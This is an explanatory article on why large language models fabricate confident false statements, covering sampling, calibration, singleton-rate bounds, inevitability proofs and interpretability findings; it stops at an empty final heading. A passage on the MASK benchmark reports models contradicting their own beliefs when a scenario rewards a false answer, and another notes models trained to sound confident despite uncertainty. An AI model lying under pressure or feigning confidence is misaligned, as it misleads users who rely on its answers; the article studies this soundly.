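# Confident fabrication and sampling temperature in large language models

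## How a language model produces an answer, and what counts as a fabrication

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek provide a chat window where a model answers questions, summarises documents and writes code. Some of its answers are fluent, specific and wrong. Most researchers call these answers hallucinations, but "fabrication" is plainer and arguably better, since the program perceives nothing.

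*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of confident fabrication. On 11 May 2025, the researchers gave DeepSeek-V3 this prompt three times: "What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? If you know, just respond with DD-MM." The model answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three dates are wrong, because the birthday of Kalai, the paper's first author, is in autumn. The model gave a different date each time, in the requested format and with no sign of doubt, although the prompt had asked for a date only if it knew. Three attempts at one question are too few to show how often this happens.

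### One token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek's model, for instance, receives the name DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K. Kalai and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many Ds the name contains, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1, and the way the name is split into tokens is part of the reason for the error.

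Given a prompt, the model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and feeds the whole text back into the model. It repeats these steps until it draws a special token that ends the output. Temperature is a setting that makes the program favour the most likely tokens more strongly when it is low and less strongly when it is high.

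The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything that came before it:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Using invented figures for the birthday example, suppose "15" has a 6 per cent chance of opening the answer and "06" has a 20 per cent chance of following "15-". Then 15-06 appears in a little over 1 per cent of runs, and other dates fill most of the rest. After "15-" hardly anything fits except a month, and no built-in step checks whether the model had learned the date. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens with its own probability, and it appears only if those tokens are drawn.

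Reasoning models run the same loop, but they write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them more room to work something out. For example, DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, spelled the name letter by letter and counted one D.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of text, whatever order the words come out in. They reject the word-by-word loop as the cause because people also utter one word at a time.

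### Continuing a document and answering a request

The first stage of training produces a base model, which is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. If a document begins "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a base model continues it with a date, because dates follow such words in biographies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this opening in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and point out that a well-trained model should spell the continuation correctly but may invent the date if the birthday was missing from the training text.

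Developers train the model further on example answers and with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which treats its input as a request to answer. Chat products use these models.

A user might ask for the full reference of a 1987 article by Halvorsen on memory in limpets, when no such article exists. A base model treats the request as the beginning of a document and continues it. It might add another request, as in a list of library enquiries, or a reply from an imaginary forum member. If the prompt looks like a half-finished bibliography, the model will probably fill in a journal, a volume and page numbers, since bibliographies usually contain them. An instruction-tuned model replies to the user. It may abstain, by saying that it has no record of the article and asking for more detail, or it may supply a journal,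 a volume and page numbers. These details may be no different from the base model's, but the reader has more reason to believe them because they are presented as an answer.

Kalai and colleagues asked three chat models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, which dates from 2001. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave a title about boosting and online algorithms and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles were wrong. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked newer models what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek gave three unrelated expansions, all wrong, including the name of a fund supposedly listed in New York.

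*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests that measure fabrication. One task asks about things that sound plausible but do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. The right response is to decline, and any description of the shop counts as a failure.

### What counts as a fabrication

A fabrication is a plausible, specific statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported. A specific statement gives a detail such as "September 30" rather than "sometime in autumn". The definition excludes short stories that users request and guesses that the model labels as guesses, because neither is presented as fact. A lucky guess presented as fact still counts, because it has no support. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that a model guessing a birthday at random has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A test that only compares answers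 with a key would mark the right date correct, even though it has no more support than a wrong one.

The older term, "hallucination", has had several meanings. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation research, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything the source document did not support, true or not, and with chatbots it came to include factual errors in general. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also counts logical contradictions.

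*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses a narrower term, "confabulations", for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that starts the random draws). When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. The three birthdays are also confabulations. A model can also produce the same invention every time, which the term does not cover.

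Outdated facts are a different fault. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which names Tokyo, in 2021, as the latest Summer Olympics. The 2024 Paris games have made that answer wrong, but it agrees with the training data, so they treat it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination. By the same principle, they would not count a false claim as a hallucination if the training text supports it. The principle looks weaker in that case, because to a reader a popular misconception is a plausible, specific falsehood like any other. It is also hard to apply without access to the training data. Bang and colleagues had to assume that the models they tested were trained on Wikipedia.

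The miscounted Ds are a reasoning error. The prompt contained everything needed for the right answer, so the model had no missing fact to invent. Kalai and colleagues still count this as a hallucination because the answer contradicts the prompt, so published hallucination rates may include such errors. Nonsense is easier to exclude because it is not plausible and current models rarely produce it at ordinary settings.

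Liu and colleagues sort errors by their cause. If an agent (a model that acts through software) reports that it will click a "Submit" button on a page that has none, its picture of the page is wrong, and they call the error a hallucination. If the agent has the page right but chooses a bad next step, they call it a planning error. They also exclude "incentive" errors, in which a model has internal signs of uncertainty but has learned in training to sound confident anyway. This last exclusion is hard to accept, because Kalai and colleagues treat the confident guess as the central case, and the formal test that Liu and colleagues propose would catch it too, since it checks only whether the output contains a false claim. Readers also can't tell from an answer such as "15-06" which cause produced it.

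Deliberate deception requires a gap between what a model asserts and what it otherwise treats as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is intended to make someone accept it. They define a belief as the answer the model gives consistently to neutral questions. They ask each question neutrally three times, then once in a scenario that rewards a false answer, and compare the answers. Across 1,500 examples, GPT-4o contradicted its own neutral answers 44.5 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6 per cent. The scenarios are designed so that a false answer would be intended to mislead, but the study does not test for that intention separately, so the figures are better evidence of contradiction under pressure than of deceit. When the neutral answers disagree, Ren and colleagues record "no belief"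 and no lie, so DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays would not count as a lie.

### The supplied text and the world

An error in a model's output is usually called "intrinsic" if it contradicts the text the model was given and "extrinsic" if it doesn't. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives examples of both. In one, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary says the agency rejected it, which is an intrinsic error. The extrinsic example is a claim that the "Parisian Tiger" was hunted to extinction in 1885, when no such animal ever existed. Authors differ on whether an extrinsic claim must be false or merely impossible to verify from the supplied text.

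An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. Bang and colleagues give the example of a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the Olympics took place according to the document and the model answers "Paris", the answer is factually correct but contradicts the document.

Liu and colleagues conclude that calling an output a hallucination requires first specifying what defines truth for the task, how much of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. They write this as a function T(x, c), which uses a reference world and a rule for conflicts to label a single claim c, given an input x, as true, false or unknown. An output is a hallucination if T returns false for at least one of its claims.

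Their examples show how much depends on whether a model answers from memory or from documents. A model answering from memory has only its parameters, the numbers fixed by training. If it says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the claim is false (Jon Fosse won), and nothing in the prompt could have corrected it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program first fetches documents and places them in the prompt, and an answer is grounded if those documents support it. Liu and colleagues imagine a question about the capital of Freedonia. The fetched page explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no capital, but the model replies that the capital is "Freedstadt" and that the country has two million people. Their test marks the claim about the capital as false but the claim about the population as unknown, because no document settles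 it, so the population claim passes. It is still a fabrication under a definition that includes unsupported claims.

Benchmarks differ in what they count as a fabrication, so *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses two kinds. It uses RAGTruth, in which annotators marked the faulty words in answers drawn from documents, and three HalluLens tasks, in which the model answers without documents.

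### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 80 per cent confidence and about 80 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident. The confidence may come from the token probabilities or from the model's own words ("I am 80 per cent sure"), and the two may differ.

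Kalai and colleagues explain the idea with a weather forecaster, an example they take from the statistician Philip Dawid. At a minimum, the average forecast should match the share of days on which it rains. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster could meet this standard by alternating between forecasts of 10 and 50 per cent, regardless of the weather. Dawid's stricter version applies to each forecast value separately, so it must rain on about half of the days given a 50 per cent forecast and about a tenth of those given 10 per cent.

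Even the strict version requires little knowledge. A forecaster who announced 30 per cent every morning would meet it. So would a model that had no information about a set of birthdays and gave each of the 365 dates the same probability, although any date it printed would be wrong 364 times out of 365. Unless someone extracts that low probability from the program, the user sees only a date, such as "15-06".

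## Why training on text produces false statements

False sentences in the training text explain some of a base model's errors, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model which fits its training text well should still produce false statements even if every sentence in that text is true. They released the proof as a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published it in April 2026. The inequalities are the same in both versions, but the *Nature* version numbers them differently and adds an experiment on how tests score answers.

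The proof is harder than it sounds because some models never make false statements. One example is a model that always outputs "I don't know", and another is a model that recites a random document from error-free training text. Kalai and colleagues point out in the preprint that neither model achieves the goal of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of text. A model that matched it perfectly would also make no errors, but training it would take a prohibitive amount of data. The theorem therefore has to be limited to models that learn from a finite sample and match the distribution reasonably well.

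### From judging a text to writing one

The proof is a reduction, meaning that it shows one task, writing true text, to be at least as hard as another, judging whether a given text is valid. Kalai and colleagues call this second, yes-or-no task the Is-It-Valid problem.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" divides the set of all plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. The paper then describes an imaginary test in which a classifier has to label each item as valid or an error. Half of the items come from the training distribution, which is assumed to contain only valid text, and the other half are picked uniformly at random from E. Guessing by coin toss would get half of the labels wrong on average.

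Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise it counts as an error. Theorem 1 then links the two tasks:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The generation error rate is the chance that a text drawn from the model is an error. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the model labels wrongly when used as a classifier. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, and δ (delta) measures miscalibration.

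The factor of 2 comes from treating the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts a false text, the model must generate that text with a probability above 1/|E|. The test contains the same text with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), because false texts make up half the test. Every wrongly accepted text therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misclassification rate.

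Now suppose the classifier rejects valid texts that make up 30 per cent of the training distribution, and therefore 15 per cent of the test. About 30 per cent of a calibrated model's output also falls among the low-scoring texts. Very little of that output can be valid, since each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|E| and all of them together at most |V|/|E|. Nearly all of it must therefore be errors, so the share of errors in the model's output is about twice the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong by rejecting valid texts.

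A birthday that the training text never mentions gives a simple check of the bound. If the model never abstains and spreads its probability evenly, each date gets 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and mislabels half of the test. With one valid date, 364 wrong ones and a δ of zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73 per cent. The model's real error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73 per cent.

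Theorem 2 extends the result to models that respond to prompts. The ratio becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt. The bound is weak when a prompt has few wrong answers, as with true-or-false questions. A separate theorem covers multiple choice.

### Why pretraining makes a model calibrated

The argument depends on δ being small, where δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that scores above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that does. An auditor could estimate δ from samples of each.

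Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to its training text. Suppose 60 per cent of the training text scores above the threshold but only 50 per cent of the model's output does. Raising the probabilities of all the high-scoring texts by the same small factor, and lowering the rest to compensate, would reduce the loss. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this change should end up with a small δ, the gap between the two percentages.

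This is a modest requirement, since a model that gave every text the same probability would also have a δ of zero. The evidence from real models is weaker than the mathematical argument, though. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which the new theorems generalise, reprints a chart in which GPT-4 is well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The chart comes from a multiple-choice exam, where the model only has to pick a letter. In free text, the relevant probability is that of a fact across all its wordings, and Kalai and Vempala concede that this may be intractable to measure because a fact has exponentially many wordings.

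### Facts that appear only once

Statements are hard to classify when they follow no pattern that a model can learn. Base models rarely misspell words because they can learn spelling patterns from many examples, but nobody can work out a person's birthday from other people's. To estimate how much of this patternless material the training text leaves out, Kalai and colleagues use a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

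If a naturalist has recorded 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, Turing's estimate of the chance that her next butterfly will be a new species is 20 per cent. This is because a butterfly picked at random from her records is a fair stand-in for the next one she will meet, and its species is missing from the other 99 records only if it is one of the 20 she has seen once.

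Kalai and colleagues model "arbitrary facts" as questions that each have one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to any other. Each training example contains either that answer or an abstention. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of training examples, N. By Turing's reasoning, this rate approximates the share of future examples that would contain an answer the model has never seen.

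The supplementary proofs to the *Nature* article get from there to an error rate with what Kalai and colleagues call the key trick. Training cannot depend on an answer that the training text leaves out, so one may imagine that someone draws the answer only after training has finished. On those questions no classifier can beat a coin. It therefore mislabels about half of the missing share, and the factor of 2 from the reduction restores the whole of it. With at least 99 per cent probability:

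error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and an abstention. The third term allows for an unlucky sample and shrinks as N grows. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates and a singleton rate of 0.20, the bound is as follows.

| Training examples (N) | Sampling term | Lower bound on error rate, before subtracting δ |
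|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.42 | below zero, so no information |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.193 |

With these figures, the bound rises above zero only at about 330,000 examples. At 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated model must err at least 18 per cent of the time.

Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that does not do much worse than that, with an error rate of at most about 20.1 per cent in the same case. It memorises every answer it has seen. On any other question, it abstains exactly as often as the training distribution does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Putting more abstentions into the training text would therefore not fully solve the problem, because a model can match how often writers say "I don't know" about a question without saying it when the model itself lacks the answer.

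In the *Nature* article's simpler version of the result, if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of them. The percentage is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose a text mentions 20 people's birthdays once each and another 80 people's ten times each. The people mentioned once are a fifth of the total, but they supply only 20 of the 820 mentions, so the singleton rate is about 2.4 per cent. The theorem's error rate is also weighted by how often each question comes up, so someone who asks mostly about obscure people should expect a much higher rate than the bound suggests.

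Kalai and Vempala's original version did not include prompts or abstentions. Their example is a sentence about Alexa Wilkins, who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular place last Tuesday because of the reviews. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that writes whole sentences like this will nearly always be making them up. They reason that if half of all such sentences appear once in the training data, a calibrated model should be wrong in about half of those it generates. They expect one-off facts, such as those in the minutes of public meetings, to remain common even in a corpus the size of the web, and developers also remove duplicates before training.

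The theory is much less able to explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so a real article usually appears on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. The singleton rate for articles should therefore be low, and Kalai and Vempala accept that a model is then not statistically bound to invent titles. Country capitals also have a singleton rate near zero, and models rarely get those wrong, so something other than the singleton rate must explain the difference.

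### Causes other than missing facts

The model itself may be one cause of false statements. The reduction applies whenever classification is hard, and classification can be hard even with plenty of data if the model cannot represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the previous two. In their example, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" can only end with "her mind" and "his mind" respectively. A trigram model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it gives "her" the same probability in each. Raising that probability reduces errors on the first sentence but increases them on the second, so the average error rate across the two is at least one half.

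Letter counting is a modern case of the same problem, since models receive tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1 can spell a name out, which suggests that the weakness lies in the model rather than the data. Kalai and colleagues suspect that false references have a similar cause, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would. Their explanation is plausible, but they do not measure this difference in reliability.

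The preprint lists further causes of error. Base models repeat some of the mistakes and conspiracy theories found in large collections of text. Kalai and colleagues don't analyze this formally, because the effect is obvious and can only push the error rate above their bound. A question may also differ from anything in the training data. Their example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which a model may answer wrongly if it has mostly seen straightforward comparisons of weight. Other tasks, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message, require more computation than is feasible. A model can still abstain, but a calibrated one trained on dialogues that contain the right decryptions will sometimes produce a wrong one.

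### Experiments with small models

Nobody can count how often every fact appears in a commercial model's training data, so tests of the theory use small models and artificial data. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) controlled how often each fact appeared and measured how often the trained model produced false statements. They use "monofact rate" for what Kalai and colleagues later called the singleton rate.

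The simplest models were bigrams, which predict each item from the one before. Each model trained on 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 new records. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate climbed in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

The direction is as predicted, but the singleton rate alone would have overestimated the errors by a factor of two. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate in these models. The singleton rate is therefore not a forecast of a model's error rate. Miao and Kearns treat the inequality as a guide and do not check it strictly, because the relationship varied with the model and the data.

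Miao and Kearns also tested whether deliberately worsening calibration would reduce hallucinations, as the inequality allows. They fine-tuned four older language models, two from the T5 family and two versions of GPT-2, on invented biographies. In one run with T5-Small, the monofact rate was about 28 per cent. Near the end of training, they repeated 5 per cent of the biographies ten times. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40 per cent, while the error rate on direct questions about the biographies stayed about the same. Miao and Kearns think the repetition makes the model overconfident about facts it has already learned, so it generates those more often and facts it has barely learned less often.

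The 40 per cent figure needs two qualifications. First, the results were weaker for the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chat models than T5 is. Repeating examples early in training reduced their hallucination by only 8 to 10 per cent, and repeating them late increased it. Second, the measure counts false statements in text that the model writes without being asked a question. A model can therefore score better by writing about familiar subjects, without becoming more accurate when someone asks about an unfamiliar one.

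Kalai and colleagues write in *Nature* that this work "largely corroborates" the relationship. It is the best evidence available for the theory, but it is not fully independent. The journal version, from February 2026, lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala. Miao and Kearns also thank both men for discussions. The fine-tuning experiments used only 10,000 short, invented biographies, and it is unknown whether the same numbers would hold for pretraining on a large part of the web.

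### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to calibrated models, and a developer can give up calibration. In their introduction, they explicitly deny that language models will always fabricate, although their title sounds like a claim that they will. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that never fabricates, which anyone could build from a database of questions and answers plus a calculator. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, adds 3 and 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else.

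The inequality accounts for this system through δ. Suppose the singleton rate is 0.20 and a model abstains on every question whose answer it never saw. In about 20 per cent of cases, the model outputs "I don't know" where the training distribution would have given an answer. This difference makes δ about 0.20, so the lower bound drops to zero. The model avoids errors by predicting text less accurately, which is why pretraining alone would not produce it.

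However, miscalibration alone does not prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, looked for the simplest property that makes errors unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's original framework. They chose innovation, their term for the probability that a model produces a statement outside its training data. Calibration combined with enough missing facts implies innovation, and innovation implies hallucination with high probability. A badly calibrated model that still makes new statements will therefore still make false ones. The database avoids this because it only repeats stored answers. The calculator produces new statements, but sums follow rules, and the framework covers only facts that no rule can determine.

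Das and Srivastava also expose some limits of the 2023 theory. One version of its bound includes a penalty that grows with the size of the training data, so with enough data the bound no longer rules out a model that never hallucinates. Kalai and Vempala removed the penalty by making an assumption about the probabilities of unseen statements. Das and Srivastava remove it without that assumption and conclude that more data cannot eliminate hallucination as long as the model innovates.

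A more basic limitation is that the framework treats anything the data source might contain as fact. If the source is Wikipedia, that includes its myths. The framework also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for what strangers ate for lunch but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce a correct sum it never saw. Das and Srivastava defend the simplifications by arguing that realistic complications, such as errors in the data, would either not change the conclusion or strengthen it. Their argument addresses such errors but does not extend the result to facts that a model can infer.

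Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Their result covers every language model that a computer can run, calibrated or not. They prove it by diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list all the models in some family as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the correct answer to s₀ as something other than what h₀ outputs, the correct answer to s₁ as something other than what h₁ outputs, and so on, which makes every model in the list wrong at least once. A small change to the construction makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs.

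The proof is valid, but it establishes less than the title suggests. Xu and colleagues count any departure from the single correct output as a hallucination, including "I don't know" unless that is the correct output. The database system therefore hallucinates constantly by their definition, although it never makes a false claim. They also construct the correct answers to differ from the outputs of the models on the list. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and notes that it requires the truth to be definable outside the set of models. The proof doesn't show that the questions people actually ask have answers of this kind.

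*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) partly addresses the second weakness by proving that there is one fixed set of acceptable answers for which every language model fails on infinitely many inputs. But as the title indicates, infinitely many errors can still be rare. For example, a model that failed only on prompts longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many inputs, but most users would never see a failure.

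In OpenAI's summary of its research, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that false statements are inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. They concede that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, since some real questions cannot be answered. Their argument is the stronger one, because an abstention asserts nothing false. But their counterexample is a very limited product. People use language models largely for questions that nobody has stored an answer to, and a system that attempts those needs some way to tell which of its new statements are likely to be true.

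## What happens inside a model when it lacks the fact

A model can abstain on the right questions only if its internal state differs between facts it has learned and facts it has not. Since 2024, researchers have found such differences in several models. Many of these differences reflect whether a name is familiar, so they are unreliable when the name is well known but the requested fact is not.

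For every token, a model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that tends to appear with one recognisable subject, such as Texas or an unfamiliar name. Researchers find features by training a second network to rebuild the activations from a few patterns at a time. They can then raise or lower a feature's activity while the model runs, an intervention often called steering. If the output changes as expected, the feature can influence the answer, although it may not do so in normal use.

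### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without any chat formatting, it worked like a base model and completed the sentence with "pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a user's question, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

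To trace the difference, the researchers built a substitute network with 30 million features that approximates the original, and mapped how the features raised or lowered one another's activity. In the chat version, features for sport push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features that are active on almost any chat prompt switch this group on, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

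Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account on Claude itself by changing the features' activity.

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Raise "known answer" and "known entity" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Lower "known answer" features | Sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" |
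| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Raise "unknown name" features | Does not refuse |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Raise "known answer" features | Fabricates an answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Lower "known answer" and "known entity" features | Eventually refuses |

The last two questions show how a fabrication can arise without any intervention. Claude normally declined to name a paper by Batson, who co-wrote the study. For Karpathy, a much better-known researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active on Karpathy's name, though more weakly than on Jordan's, and they suppressed the "can't answer" group. The name was familiar enough to override the default refusal even though the model could not supply a correct title. This may help to explain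 invented references, which the singleton rate accounts for poorly, but it is a single case.

The failed attempt to make Claude refuse the Jordan question suggests that this account is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues also had to use interventions much stronger than the features' ordinary activity, and they conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from that quarter.

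### Known and unknown names in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. They then scored each feature by how well it separated the two groups:

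separation score = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active

To find features that mark known entities, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They ranked features by their worst score across the four types of entity, so that a feature that worked only for films would not rank first. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the best "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", while the best "known" feature was active on the three real names.

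Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model but tested their effect on the instruction-tuned version. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities, and it refused to answer some. Strengthening the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100 per cent, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced them. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent details about a non-existent player. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama.

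They interpret this as evidence that tuning reused something the model had already learned in pretraining. A familiarity signal is useful to a base model because it should continue a sentence about a famous player with the right team, but can continue one about an unknown player with any plausible team. Tuning could then train the model to answer "I don't know" when the signal indicates that a name is unfamiliar.

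The features also affected recall. Attention heads are parts of the model that copy information from one position in the text to another, and some carry facts about a name to where the answer begins. These heads gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced that weight even for known names, which suggests that the feature can interfere with recall as well as encourage a refusal.

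A model can recognize an entity and still get facts about it wrong. A small follow-up on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, tested the steering method in Arabic. Gemma's Arabic answers were sometimes wrong (it put the Eiffel Tower in Dubai), but the steering worked on the wrong answer too.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) makes the broader claim that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about a subject, whether or not the result is true. The study separates false answers that draw on associations with the subject from those that do not. The researchers trained models to refuse using 1,000 false answers that did not draw on associations, alongside 1,000 correct answers that they left unchanged. The models then refused in only 28 per cent of the cases where false answers did draw on associations.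 Training directly on these association-based answers raised the rate to just 33 per cent on new examples, apparently because their internal states vary too much from subject to subject to share a pattern. Karpathy's supposed paper looks like an association-based error.

### How much the features matter in normal use

An intervention can push a feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text, and the model may then refuse for reasons that have little to do with how it normally works. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested for this with Ferrando and colleagues' features in the smaller Gemma. They first reproduced the original effect, with strong steering increasing abstention from 33 to 79 per cent on 400 questions about unknown entities.

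They then changed the "unknown" feature only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range increased abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Setting it to the extreme value that the published steering reaches increased abstention by 12 points.

Another test used 148 pairs of questions, each pair having one question about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown ones. If the "unknown" feature caused this difference, copying its value from the unknown question into the known one should reproduce most of it. Copying reproduced about 12 per cent, and the same test on the "known" feature gave about 5 per cent, with neither result distinguishable from zero. The method seems sensitive enough to detect an effect, because a separate feature for refusing instructions raised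 refusals by 29 points when Che and Li set it to a natural value.

They also compared questions that used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", with questions that used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the model's whole internal state at that position from one prompt to the other recovered nearly all of the gain, but copying only the "known" feature recovered none. The useful information was therefore at that position, but the feature that researchers had labelled "known entity" did not carry it.

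Che and Li got better results in one model with a broader measure, the average difference between activations on known and unknown entities, treated as a single direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value of this direction from unknown to known questions reproduced 89 per cent of the difference in abstention, but the reverse edit removed only 7 per cent of it. In Gemma the figures were 27 and 61 per cent. Llama's result would make sense if several parts of the model carried the same information, since one part would be enough to cause a refusal but losing it would change little.

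Two other follow-ups from 2026, summarised by Che and Li, also found that detecting a missing fact is easier than controlling the response. Galeone and colleagues found that the directions that detect invented entities can differ from those that steer refusals. In a Qwen model, Vicentino found that steering one feature did not improve calibration and switching off several increased hallucination.

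This evidence weakens the claim that a single feature determines whether Gemma abstains. It weakens the account of Claude less, because that account involves groups of features acting together, but nobody has published the same test on Claude's circuit. The interventions on Claude also had to be unusually strong, so the default refusal is best treated as a well-supported part of the explanation for a few prompts in one model.

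### Neurons associated with hallucination

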